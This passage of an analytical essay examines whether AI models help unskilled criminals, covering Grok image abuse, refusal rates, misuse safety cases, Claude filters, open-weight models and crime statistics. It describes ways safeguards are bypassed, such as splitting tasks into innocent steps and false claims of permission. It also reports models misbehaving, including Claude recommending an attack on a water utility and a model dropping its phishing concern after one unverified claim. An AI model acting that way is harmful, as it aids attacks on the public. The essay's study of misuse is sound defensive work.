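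School pupils are especially exposed, because classmates already have photos of one another. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit that three teenagers in Tennessee filed against Musk's companies. The teenagers allege that abusers used yearbook and school dance photos of one of them to generate illegal sexual material and then spread it online. Dupré doesn't say whether the abusers were pupils, but a pupil would have had everything they needed. A 14-year-old with a phone can use a nudify app as effectively as an adult programmer.

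### When the output is the harm

A sexualised image of a real person does harm as soon as other people can see it. Grok's account published each image as it made it, so the user had no further work to do. In hacking and biology, the model's output is only one step towards the harm. A novice with a correct plan for assembling DNA still has to make it work in the lab, and the man who broke into 14 companies is not known to have earned anything from the break-ins.

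How much an attacker's lack of skill matters depends on the harm. In the earlier formula for expected attacks, the chance of success at image abuse is close to 100 per cent for anyone using a model that complies with such requests. Attackers' lack of skill therefore protects no one, and a better model can hardly raise the success rate. The number of victims depends on how many people choose to do it and how often, and a prominent post, a free feature or a subscription rule can change both within days.

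Novices have so little chance of succeeding with a biological weapon that even a large rise in the number who try might add few successes. Hacking falls between biological weapons and image abuse, and is becoming more like image abuse because AI agents now carry out many of the steps.

The same fake image can also be used for another crime, such as blackmail. A blackmailer has to reach the victim, make a credible threat and collect the money without being traced, and any of those steps can fail. The picture harms the victim whether or not the blackmail works.

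Uplift trials are worth running when nobody knows how much of a model's help leads to real harm, but they are hardly needed when the output itself is the harm. Researchers would have to ask volunteers to make abusive images with and without the model, and the result with the model is already clear. AI Forensics found that Grok's users got what they wanted from simple, direct requests, without bypassing any safeguard.

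A trial with willing volunteers couldn't show how many people would have used another tool if Grok had refused. A more informative test would compare traffic to nudify sites in Malaysia and Indonesia, which blocked Grok, with traffic in neighbouring countries that didn't. Committed users may be hard to deter. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums for making such images, which found that activity did not fall after a new American regulation. But those users had sought out a specialist forum, while many people on X had merely seen others making the images.

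Closing an account after the images are made also achieves less than it does in hacking, where a company may catch an attacker before the break-in is complete. Victims can't count on quick removal either. In a 2024 audit of X, also cited by Fontana and colleagues, researchers reported test images as non-consensual nudity, and X removed none within three weeks. X quickly removed the images they reported as copyright violations.

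## How well safeguards stop unskilled users

Most people who used Grok to undress strangers in images encountered no safeguard. Models did refuse some requests in the hacking and biology trials and in attacks on real companies. Four of these studies give a rough idea of how often the models refused.

### How often models refused

| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | People with AI who met at least one refusal | Half |
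| Aguirre and colleagues | Of those people, the share who needed three or more follow-ups | 40% |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | People with AI whose written answers gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards | 89.6% |
| OALABS | Policy blocks in one attacker's logs | 10 in more than 1,000 sessions |
| Che and colleagues | Refusals when researchers asked for a harmful task in parts | Rare |

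The first and third rows seem to conflict because the studies counted different things. Half the people in one trial met refusals, while nine in ten in another apparently had no trouble. If a model refuses 1 per cent of requests at random, someone who makes 70 requests in a day has about an even chance of meeting at least one refusal. A study of such users would report a refusal rate of about 50 per cent if it counted people, but 1 per cent if it counted requests.

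The 89.6 per cent figure is also weaker than it sounds. The abstract says these participants reported little difficulty, but the analysis found only that they gave "no indication of difficulty". The researchers used software, including language models, to look for signs of difficulty in what participants wrote. A participant who was refused twice but didn't mention it would count as having had no difficulty. The same analysis found no significant difference in signs of refusal between people with AI and people without it, who had no model to refuse them, so written answers were probably a poor place to look for refusals.

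OALABS counted ten blocks in 1,000 sessions, nine from Claude and one from Codex. The share of the attacker's harmful requests that the agents refused could be higher or lower than 1 per cent, because a session can contain many requests and some of his sessions were harmless, such as the one in which he had Claude edit his résumé. OALABS also ran into several blocks while using Claude to build the program that read the logs, so the safeguards may have been reacting more to how a request looked than to what the person intended.

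Che and colleagues tested ten models from four families. The models rarely refused when asked for a task one step at a time, even though they recognised the safety concern in a separate test. This matters for low-skill attackers because beginners tend to work that way anyway.

A case reported in *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026), by the security vendor ThreatDown, fits this finding. In early 2026, an attacker with no background in industrial control systems was using Claude to survey targets in Mexico. Claude found the control interface of a water utility in Monterrey without being asked to, correctly identified it as critical infrastructure, and recommended attacking it. The attack failed, but ThreatDown does not attribute the failure to a safeguard.

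The models also differed between studies, and some models refuse much more often than others, as Reflection AI found when it compared Beam with Kimi K3.

None of these rates measures how many people gave up, though RAND's count of follow-ups comes closest. About 78 people in its trial had AI, so roughly 39 met refusals and 16 of them needed three or more follow-ups. If each follow-up took five minutes (an invented figure), three would take 15 minutes, or 3 per cent of an eight-hour session. That delay would be a nuisance but is unlikely to affect whether someone completes an attack. But the volunteers had agreed to keep working, whereas an attacker who meets a refusal might lose interest or worry about being reported.

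### Why a model cannot check permission

Penetration testers and criminals both look for exposed services, write code to exploit flaws and try to move deeper into a network. OALABS remarks that an authorised test and a ransomware attack often differ only in who pays for the report.

The owner's permission makes the work legitimate, but a model in a chat window cannot confirm it. A claim of permission does not help separate honest people from liars, because liars can type it just as easily. Cisco Talos found that plain, untrue claims were enough for most of the attackers it studied, across different models and platforms. None of them needed anything technically sophisticated.

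When a person who seemed to be a novice wanted to test a company's systems, some models asked for evidence of permission, such as the rules of the company's bug bounty programme or a written agreement. This makes lying slightly harder, but a model can only read the document and cannot phone the company to check that it is real.

A model can also raise a valid concern and then explain it away. The bulk email operator described earlier planned to write to people who had never signed up for the service. The model first objected that the messages would be close to phishing. After the operator made one unverified claim about where the addresses came from, the model reversed its judgement, then produced its own innocent explanation for the evidence against the claim.

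People also have trouble telling authorized security work from attacks. Cisco Talos had 64 sessions from one Brazilian operator, far more than a model has when it must decide about a single request, and still could not determine whether the work was authorized. Some evidence, including test spreadsheets and a report with a security company's name on it, suggested an ordinary security consultant. Other evidence suggested that the operator did not have permission for everything. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that the models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do security work for a living.

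OALABS opposes stricter refusals because its researchers think they would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can switch to older or less restrictive models, according to Help Net Security. The argument is convincing about defenders, since they are the ones who mostly obey the rules, but the effect on attackers depends on how good the alternative models are. If a less restrictive model is several months behind, an attacker who has to switch loses some capability, and a novice loses more than an expert because the novice relies on the model for everything.

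Safeguards may work better at steps that legitimate users seldom need. When the man who broke into 14 companies asked how to make money from the stolen data, Claude and Codex often recognised correctly that this was unlikely to be part of an authorised test. A refusal at that stage can reduce the attacker's profit but can't prevent the break-in.

### How delay can deter

A safeguard that everyone could eventually get past may still stop most people, because many will give up first. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model. Of these, 950 are casual and have a 40 per cent chance of giving up at each obstacle, while the other 50 are determined and have a 5 per cent chance. After five obstacles, about 74 casual and 39 determined people remain. The safeguards have stopped nearly 90 per cent of the group without making misuse impossible for anyone. The remaining group is more dangerous on average,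 because theất determined now make up a third of it instead of a twentieth.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a method for estimating risk in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Theirs is for an imaginary company whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count only attempts that take more than two weeks.

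Their formula for the expected harm in a year is:

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from each success. The chance that a person succeeds after spending time *t* is *p*(*t*), and *f*(*t*) describes how long different people are willing to keep trying. The integral averages the chance of success over these people. The harm that the model adds is the result for a world with the model minus the result for a world without it.

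Safeguards change *p*(*t*) in the formula. Without safeguards, a person who makes *Q* useful requests a day takes *r*/*Q* days to make *r* of them. With safeguards, the same requests take *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. The person reaches the same chance of success later, and some people will have given up by then.

For example, suppose a project takes 200 requests at 10 a day, or 20 days. If getting an answer to each request takes an extra two hours, the safeguards add 400 hours, or 50 eight-hour days, and the project takes 70 days. Righetti's estimates of how long would-be biological attackers persist suggest how much such a delay could matter. By these estimates, among those who put in at least a month, 32 per cent would stick with a project for three months and 8 per cent for a year. Suppose a project takes a year without AI and three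 months with an unprotected model. Safeguards that add three months to the project with the model would reduce the share who finish from 32 to 16 per cent, cancelling two-thirds of the increase that the model caused.

To estimate *E*(*r*), the company pays a "red team" of testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long they take. Clymer and colleagues want these testers to be more capable than the novices they stand in for, and to earn large sums for succeeding, so that the estimate is cautious. They measure account bans separately and convert them into time. If an account lasts for 20 harmful requests and a new one takes two days to get, a project of 200 requests loses about 20 days to bans. Identity checks increase this delay, while stolen accounts reduce it. The man who broke into 14 companies had several stolen accounts.

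The biggest threat to this argument is that someone could publish a method of getting around the safeguards that works for every request. In the example, each request takes two hours because the person has to start again each time. A published method would cut that delay to almost nothing for everyone else. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with illustrative figures. Risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level after such a method appeared, because novices still needed months to do the work, so a company that responded within one month would be in time. They call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs.

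The method suits slow harms such as biological weapons much better than fast ones. Clymer and colleagues say the case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to do significant harm, or when harm follows too quickly for the company to react. In RAND's retest, agents solved each hacking challenge in under an hour, so a safeguard failure lasting a single afternoon could matter a great deal in hacking. Producing an abusive image takes only one request.

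The biology study suggests a different way to delay attackers, which is to give them plausible but wrong answers. It argues that this may work better than refusing, because a refusal prompts a determined person to look elsewhere, while a wrong answer wastes the person's time without warning. A novice would often not notice the error. However, the study's trial did not compare the two approaches, and a deceptive model would also mislead any legitimate scientist it mistook for an attacker. Scientists who knew this could happen would have reason to doubt every answer.

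### Filters and verified access

The refusal rates above mostly come from 2025 models, which relied heavily on their own judgement. Anthropic's strongest models now also have separate filters. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, June 2026) announced two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters for subjects such as hacking. Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards lifted and went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

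When a filter blocks a request to Fable, a weaker Claude model responds instead. In Fable 5.2, the current version, Opus 4.8 handles blocked hacking requests and Opus 5 handles blocked biology requests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Opus 4.8 can still refuse, but it is newer than both Opus 4.5, which the Addis Ababa attacker used, and Opus 4.6, which solved RAND's challenges. The filter therefore keeps novices away from the newest abilities without cutting off AI help altogether.

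Anthropic said in June that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Even a good filter will mostly catch harmless users, because attackers are so rare. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are malicious, and a filter catches 95 per cent of those and 4 per cent of the rest. It would catch 95 malicious sessions and about 40,000 harmless ones, or roughly 420 harmless sessions for each malicious one.

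This has put pressure on Anthropic to loosen the filters. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with a fall of about 60 per cent in hacking and 40 per cent in biology. If nothing else changed in between, biology blocks are now at about 9 per cent of their original level.

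Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which may well be true, but outsiders can't check this from the number of blocks. In the invented example, a 55 per cent cut would leave about 18,000 blocks, and that total would hardly change whether the new filter caught 95 malicious sessions or only 50. Outsiders would need results from testers who tried to get past both versions of the safeguards.

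In June, the US government imposed export controls in response to a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned with a new filter that blocked this technique "in over 99% of cases". The figure covers only that technique. If 1 per cent of attempts got through at random, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Account bans are therefore important, because each failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice the person.

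After its study of banned accounts, Anthropic updated its filters to detect the highest-risk users and extended its monitoring to the kinds of behaviour that had distinguished them. When someone splits a harmful task into many innocent-looking steps, monitoring patterns of behaviour should work better than judging each request separately.

Verified access moves the decision about whom to permit out of the chat. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Company staff have time to check an applicant's identity and employer, which a model can't do in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic's earlier *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* described plans to reach more security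 teams.

Business customers outside the verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. The product limits what users can do, so Anthropic depends less on knowing who they are.

These arrangements should obstruct low-skill attackers, who are unlikely to belong to a security company that could apply for access. They also obstruct some legitimate users, because Fable's filters block penetration testing for everyone, and a student or hobbyist who looks for flaws has to use a weaker model. Verification establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. An attacker who stole a verified organisation's access would get the stronger model without having to deceive it. Criminals already trade in ordinary stolen access, and access to Mythos would presumably be worth more.

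Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, the public version is only as safe as its filters. Anthropic seems to doubt that its current filters are good enough for future models. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as making sure that safety measures keep up with the pace of development. Existing models remain available.

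Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main purposes were to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. No security incident prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) notes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei, the company's CEO, could extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. Protecting the parameters also helps prevent misuse, because a thief could run the model without Anthropic's filters.

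Amodei argues that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers choose and how they test them. This is mostly true of a model that stays on the developer's computers, but much less true once anyone can download the model.

### Models without refusals

In July 2026, ThreatDown found more than 6,000 open-weight models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that were labeled as having no safeguards. People downloaded these models more than 22 million times in 30 days.

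The 22 million downloads don't show how many people use these models, let alone how many are criminals, because one person may download several models and automated systems download the same one repeatedly. Many people want an unrestricted model for fiction, for research or because refusals annoy them. ThreatDown sells security software, and it relied on the labels, which don't show how well a model can hack. Removing refusals lets a model answer more requests but doesn't make it more capable. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, so a novice may have to rent a server or settle for a smaller model.

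Still, the figures show that finding such a model takes no skill. The Spanish-speaking attacker who switched to one had first argued at length with a mainstream model, so the safeguard only delayed that person.

Researchers disagree about how many criminals have switched to open-weight models. In June 2026, the security company ReliaQuest reported that criminals increasingly preferred open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral (Mitchell, 2026, *AI makes cybercrime faster, cheaper & harder to spot*). People on criminal forums complained repeatedly about the safeguards in Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, and one called GPT models "unusable for a long time now". But in August, Axios summarised the Cisco Talos findings as showing that hackers of all skill levels mostly used closed models.

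Both could be right, since ReliaQuest described a trend and Cisco Talos described what people were using. If the share of criminals using open-weight models had risen from 10 to 30 per cent, for example, preferences would be shifting quickly even though most criminals still used closed models.

The two companies also used different evidence. ReliaQuest relied on forum posts for this point, and people who get what they want from Claude have little reason to post a complaint. Cisco Talos studied logs left by programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which mostly run closed models, so its sample overrepresents people who use them. Neither source is enough to reliably estimate the share of criminals who use each kind of model.

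Some criminals may not know whether they are using a mainstream model or an independent criminal one. ThreatDown traced several of the most active malicious AI services and found that they rent access to mainstream providers' models. A customer could tell a forum that the big companies' models are useless while paying for a criminal chatbot that looks independent but runs on one of them.

The forum complaints are some of the better evidence that safeguards have any effect. Mitchell reports that restrictions interrupt criminals' work and make results less consistent, and that some criminals accept a weaker model because it is more predictable. That may be a good trade for an expert who can correct the weaker model's mistakes, but a novice who can't tell when the model is wrong loses more by switching, at least until the open-weight models catch up.

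## Whether crime as a whole has changed

If AI had enabled many unskilled people to commit computer crime, four things should have increased: the number of attackers, the share who are first-time offenders, attacks on poorly protected targets, and total losses. Researchers have reasonable data on losses and partial data on targets, but very little on how many attackers there are or how many are new.

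Court records can identify first-time offenders, but only those the police catch, often long after the crime. Most novices who started in 2026 would not appear in them yet. The best substitute is probably posts on criminal forums, where newcomers have traditionally gone to learn.

### Newcomers on criminal forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied how people on these forums discuss and use AI. They searched CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts kept by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (writing software by describing it to an AI model). They kept discussions that began in or after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave them 97,895 threads running to December 2025. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes the study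 as an analysis of 100 million posts, but that figure is for the whole archive, and the researchers worked with a much smaller part of it.

Software grouped the threads by topic, and two researchers read about 3,200 of them closely. Only 600 came from random samples, and a language model picked the rest as likely to be about AI coding. Hughes and colleagues found that the model's selection alone would have given a misleading picture of what forum members do. They had also asked the model to flag threads in which AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. It flagged 106, but its detailed labels were almost always wrong.

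The researchers found a lot of interest in AI but little sign that it had turned novices into capable attackers. People asked for free access to criminal chatbots and speculated about them, but hardly anyone described using one successfully. Those who got useful code from mainstream models mostly knew how to program already, and often used the code for their day jobs or hobbies. Novices still did better with ready-made scripts. The researchers found no credible accounts of anyone using a model to find a new software flaw.

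AI had a greater effect on work that needs volume more than technical skill, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising money, running social media bots and some romance scams. Even there, people had to do a lot of editing and supervision.

Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to July 2026. From January, large numbers of forum members took up Claude for coding, much as legitimate programmers did. Newcomers complained that they couldn't get useful results from it without expertise. Others announced that they had finished software with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

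The extended sample contains 175,290 threads. If the archive covered the same forums throughout, people started about 11,000 AI-related threads a month in the last seven months, up from 2,600 a month before. Hughes and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and the archive may have added forums. Even a real fourfold rise in discussion would show only that more people were interested.

A second forum study found similar problems with criminal AI services. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports that many of them just resold access to mainstream models, as ThreatDown also found. It also reports that buyers described services as short-lived, disputed their quality and worried that sellers were recording what they typed. Benoît Dupont, who co-wrote the study, suggests tracking the share of underground sales listings that mention AI as an early warning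 of wider use.

### What forums can miss

These studies are good evidence against a boom in beginners using AI on open forums before mid-2026. They are weaker evidence about beginners in general, because someone who can get all the help they need from an AI agent doesn't have to join a forum. Hughes and colleagues reply that newcomers want company and status as well as instructions. That is probably true of teenagers who want to be hackers, but less true of people who only want money or revenge.

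They also argue that if AI were useful for crime, people would be selling tools and guides based on it. This reasoning has held for earlier technologies. But when forum members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others usually told them to use the AI companies' own agents. Criminals have little to sell if a mainstream product already does the job.

Sellers also have no reason to reveal that AI wrote their products. Hughes and colleagues found no serious malware for sale with a built-in language model. But the British ransomware seller described earlier offered ordinary-looking software that Claude had apparently helped to write, and nobody could have known that from the advertisements.

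The study is also already somewhat out of date. Its data end on 10 July 2026, the month in which ARTEX came out.

### Twice as many flaws, the same share exploited

Unskilled attackers mostly rely on weaknesses that other people have found, so a change might also show up in the record of known software flaws. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that the number recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck, a company that tracks flaws, believes researchers found most of the 2026 flaws with AI's help.

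Attackers have exploited only a small share of recorded security flaws. VulnCheck counted 100,222 recorded flaws by 13 November, of which 1,363, or about 1.4 per cent, had been exploited (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). VulnCheck describes this share as stable.

If the total number of flaws doubled and attackers still used the same share of them, companies would have to defend against twice as many flaws that attackers actually use. Another count puts the 2025 total at 48,150 flaws, and 1.4 per cent of that is 674. The same share of 100,222 is about 1,400.

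The share has been steady only within 2026. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts it at 1.9 per cent for the first half of 2025 and 1.4 per cent for the first half of 2026. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 884 flaws that attackers were first seen using in 2025. By mid-November 2026 the number had risen by 54 per cent from that total, while the number of recorded flaws had more than doubled.

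The share of flaws that attackers use also depends on which flaws are counted. VulnCheck's *2026 Exploit Intelligence Report* (2026) found that attackers had used only 1 per cent of the flaws numbered in 2025 by the end of that year, because many of the 884 exploited flaws were older. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, deliberately omits the share. More organisations can now issue official numbers for flaws, which increases the recorded total without making software less secure.

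The number exploited is therefore more informative than the share. Google counts only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within the period. It counted 141 from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*). *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives VulnCheck's count for the first half of the year.

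| Source | Period | Exploited flaws | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity | 2025 | 884 | 74 |
| Garrity | January to June 2026 | 495 | 83 |
| Zero Day Clock | January to August 2026 | 674 | 84 |
| Cornelißen | January to 13 November 2026 | 1,363 | 131 |
| Greig (Google's count) | 2025 | 127 | 11 |
| Greig (Google's count) | January to August 2026 | 141 | 18 |

VulnCheck's figures show only a modest rise in the first half of 2026. If the November total measures the same thing, attackers started using 868 more flaws in the next four and a half months, more than twice the earlier monthly rate. That would be the clearest sign of change in any of the aggregate data. But Zero Day Clock, which includes VulnCheck's catalogue, had counted only 674 by the end of August, so nearly all of the acceleration would have had to come in the autumn. A difference in counting could also explain the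 apparent acceleration.

There is little sign of a surge in attacks on unknown flaws. Garrity reports that attackers used 23 per cent of the flaws in the half-year count on or before the day those flaws were made public, down from 29 per cent in 2025. That is about 116 flaws in six months, compared with an average of 128 per half-year in 2025. Google's researchers attribute the rise in their count to attackers quickly exploiting serious flaws that are already public. They think attackers may be using AI to study software fixes and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed them.

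AI also helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. Garrity identified 1,061 flaws that people credited AI with helping them find, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 2.2 per cent, which is too imprecise to show whether AI-found flaws are more or less dangerous than others. The list is also far from complete if AI really accounts for most of the flaws recorded in 2026.

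None of these counts measures attackers' skill. A flaw enters the catalogue when someone is first seen using it, and that person is often a professional. If 10,000 novices then use the same flaw, the count doesn't change. The man who got into more than 600 firewall devices by trying weak passwords would not have raised the count either.

### Attacks on easy targets

Some of the data do suggest a shift towards easier targets. Garrity found that content management systems, the software behind many ordinary websites, accounted for a third of the flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026, a larger share than in the past. Most of these flaws were in add-ons for WordPress, and many small organisations run WordPress sites without a security team.

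Better monitoring could have caused much of this increase. Patchstack and Wordfence, two companies that have greatly expanded their reporting of WordPress flaws, were the first to report 90 of the 495 exploited flaws. If they had watched fewer sites, the share would probably have been lower.

More ready-made attack code is also available, which should help low-skill attackers. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's staff had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, 87 per cent of the number for all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 40 per cent higher than the 2025 total. But fake exploits written by AI have become common, and when VulnCheck rejects an entry, it is usually because the entry contains no exploit.

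Attackers can use working exploit code almost immediately. CrowdStrike found that 88 per cent of attacks for which public exploit code existed began within 48 hours of the code's release, according to Cornelißen. VulnCheck measures from the publication of the flaw instead, and exploit code may appear weeks after that or never. Its median time to exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. Although the median fell, Garrity found that the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication had barely changed, at about 200 in the first half of 2026 compared with 194 a year earlier.

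Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31 per cent of breaches began with an exploited flaw, which overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. Exploiting a flaw generally takes more technical knowledge than using a stolen password, so one would expect this shift if AI were spreading that knowledge. But the share could also have risen because companies protected their passwords better. The data are from 2025, when most novices with chatbots still failed at difficult attacks in trials, so professionals seem more likely than novices to have caused the shift.

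### Losses reported to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) publishes one of the largest official counts of losses. According to PPC Land, people reported losing $20.877 billion in 2025, 26 per cent more than in 2024. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that complaints rose 17 per cent, from 859,532 to 1,008,597. Most of the rise in losses came from more complaints, because the average loss per complaint rose only about 7 per cent.

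The 2025 report was the first to count complaints that mention AI separately. It recorded 22,364 of them (2.2 per cent of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3 per cent of all losses). Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion, so the AI-related complaints could account for at most about a fifth of the rise, even if none of those crimes would have happened without AI.

These figures could be much too low. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI warned of this. Victims would notice few traces of AI, because a fraudulent email looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. True AI-related losses would have to be nearly five times the recorded figure to account for the whole rise in losses, which isn't impossible. On the other hand, some victims may have mentioned AI because a fraudster sold them a fake AI investment, whether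 or not the fraudster used AI.

Fraud accounted for more than $17.7 billion, or 85 per cent of losses. Investment scams, which never required the ability to program, made up $632 million of the $893 million linked to AI. IC3 lists the ten types of crime with the largest losses, and the two for data breaches total about $1.7 billion, or 8 per cent of all losses. Ransomware is not among the ten, so its reported losses must have been below $282 million.

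Many victims never report the crime. If 10 per cent reported it in 2024 and 11.7 per cent did in 2025 (invented figures), complaints would have risen by 17 per cent with no increase in crime. Publicity about AI scams might encourage more victims to report. Losses can also rise because fraudsters recruit more staff or people have more money in cryptocurrency.

Defenders' use of AI could hide a change among attackers. If AI doubles the number of fraudulent messages while better filters halve the share that reach anyone, the number of victims stays the same. The FBI's figures would stay steady, but they would get much worse if the filters stopped improving.

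Comparing crime before and after a model's release does not solve these problems. Hughes and colleagues cite a study that found more abusive internet addresses and more reports of cryptocurrency scams after ChatGPT was released. Everyone got access at about the same time, so there was no similar group without it to show what would have happened anyway.

The FBI's figures also stop at the end of 2025, before most of the attacks with AI agents described earlier. As of early December 2026, there is no comparable total for 2026.

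### Companies' claims and practitioners' opinions

Security companies see attacks that never reach the police, so their data are hard to replace. But they also sell protection, and Hughes and colleagues point out that this gives them a reason to present small experiments by criminals as a major trend.

Security companies can also gain from playing down a threat. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers are using, so it benefits if customers believe that most flaws are harmless and that they need help identifying the rest. Its Josh Bressers responded to the 100,000 flaws by saying "We have a data problem now", a view that suits a company selling data. Garrity concludes that the dangers of AI-assisted discovery have been overhyped relative to the evidence so far. I would trust VulnCheck's counts more than either conclusion, because other organisations can check many of the counts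 against public records.

Garrity cautions, though, that attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication. They have had little time to use most of the flaws recorded in 2026, so the share exploited may rise later.

Surveys of security staff and interviews with police have a different weakness, which is that they record opinions. Suppose 70 of 100 security managers say that AI has increased attacks on their companies. Some will have examined the attacks, but others will have noticed better-written phishing emails or read about the same few cases in the news. The 70 answers may therefore rest on only a few separate observations.

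People can misjudge how much AI helps them in their own work. Hughes and colleagues cite an early-2025 study in which software developers expected AI to make them more productive, but took 19 per cent longer to finish their tasks with it. A security manager has much less information for judging how much AI helps an unknown attacker.

Interviews can still show that crimes missed by forum studies are happening, but not how often. Police and defenders report that criminals use AI, including cloned voices and fake video, for fraud, impersonation and harassment. On open forums, Hughes and colleagues found mostly speculation about using fake video in commercial fraud, but they think more professional groups may be doing it out of sight.

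### Real cases in calm totals

Even a large number of new offenders could go unnoticed in national figures. If 1,000 novices who could not have committed a computer crime without AI each used it to steal $50,000 in a year, their victims would lose $50 million. That is about 0.2 per cent of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, and about 1 per cent of the increase since 2024.

More offenders may also share the same victims. Forum members told one another that fraud markets were saturated, that prices for software work were falling and that each scheme earned less than before. If 2,000 people split the money that 1,000 used to take, the number of criminals doubles without any change in losses. This is less likely in hacking if easy targets are as plentiful as the Uber case suggests.

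Dollar totals leave out some harms. Most of the women and children in Grok's sexualised images lost no money, so even millions of images would hardly affect the FBI's figures. The break-ins by the man in Addis Ababa may have added nothing to reported losses beyond the companies' cleanup costs.

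## Forecasts, risk thresholds and policy

Crime totals arrive late, so companies and governments have to plan for new models partly from forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, checked some of these forecasts against Active Site's laboratory trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the results were known, they each predicted what share of novices in each trial group would complete all three core tasks.

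| Forecasters | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| *Actual result* | *6.6%* | *5.2%* |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, even though they knew the work best. Their median forecast for the AI group was nearly eight times the true figure. But they expected AI to multiply success by only about 1.3, while the superforecasters expected it to double success. The virologists mainly overestimated what beginners can do in eight weeks with any kind of help, possibly because people who do a procedure every week forget how hard it was to learn.

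The ranking of the groups is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists. The gap between the virologists' forecasts for the AI group and everyone else's had a P value of 0.065. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the groups kept the same order more than three-quarters of the time, which is suggestive but not strong evidence.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. The 15 forecasters who had best predicted the trial gave a median of 0.18 per cent, and their answers were nearly as spread out.

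Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the result. Of these, 26 lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and among the 15 most accurate forecasters it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent. Some of the change may have had other causes, since AI models and the news about them also changed in those three months, and the institute had no comparison group that didn't learn the result. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers, which probably partly explains why their second forecasts were much closer together.

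### Why risk rises less than ability

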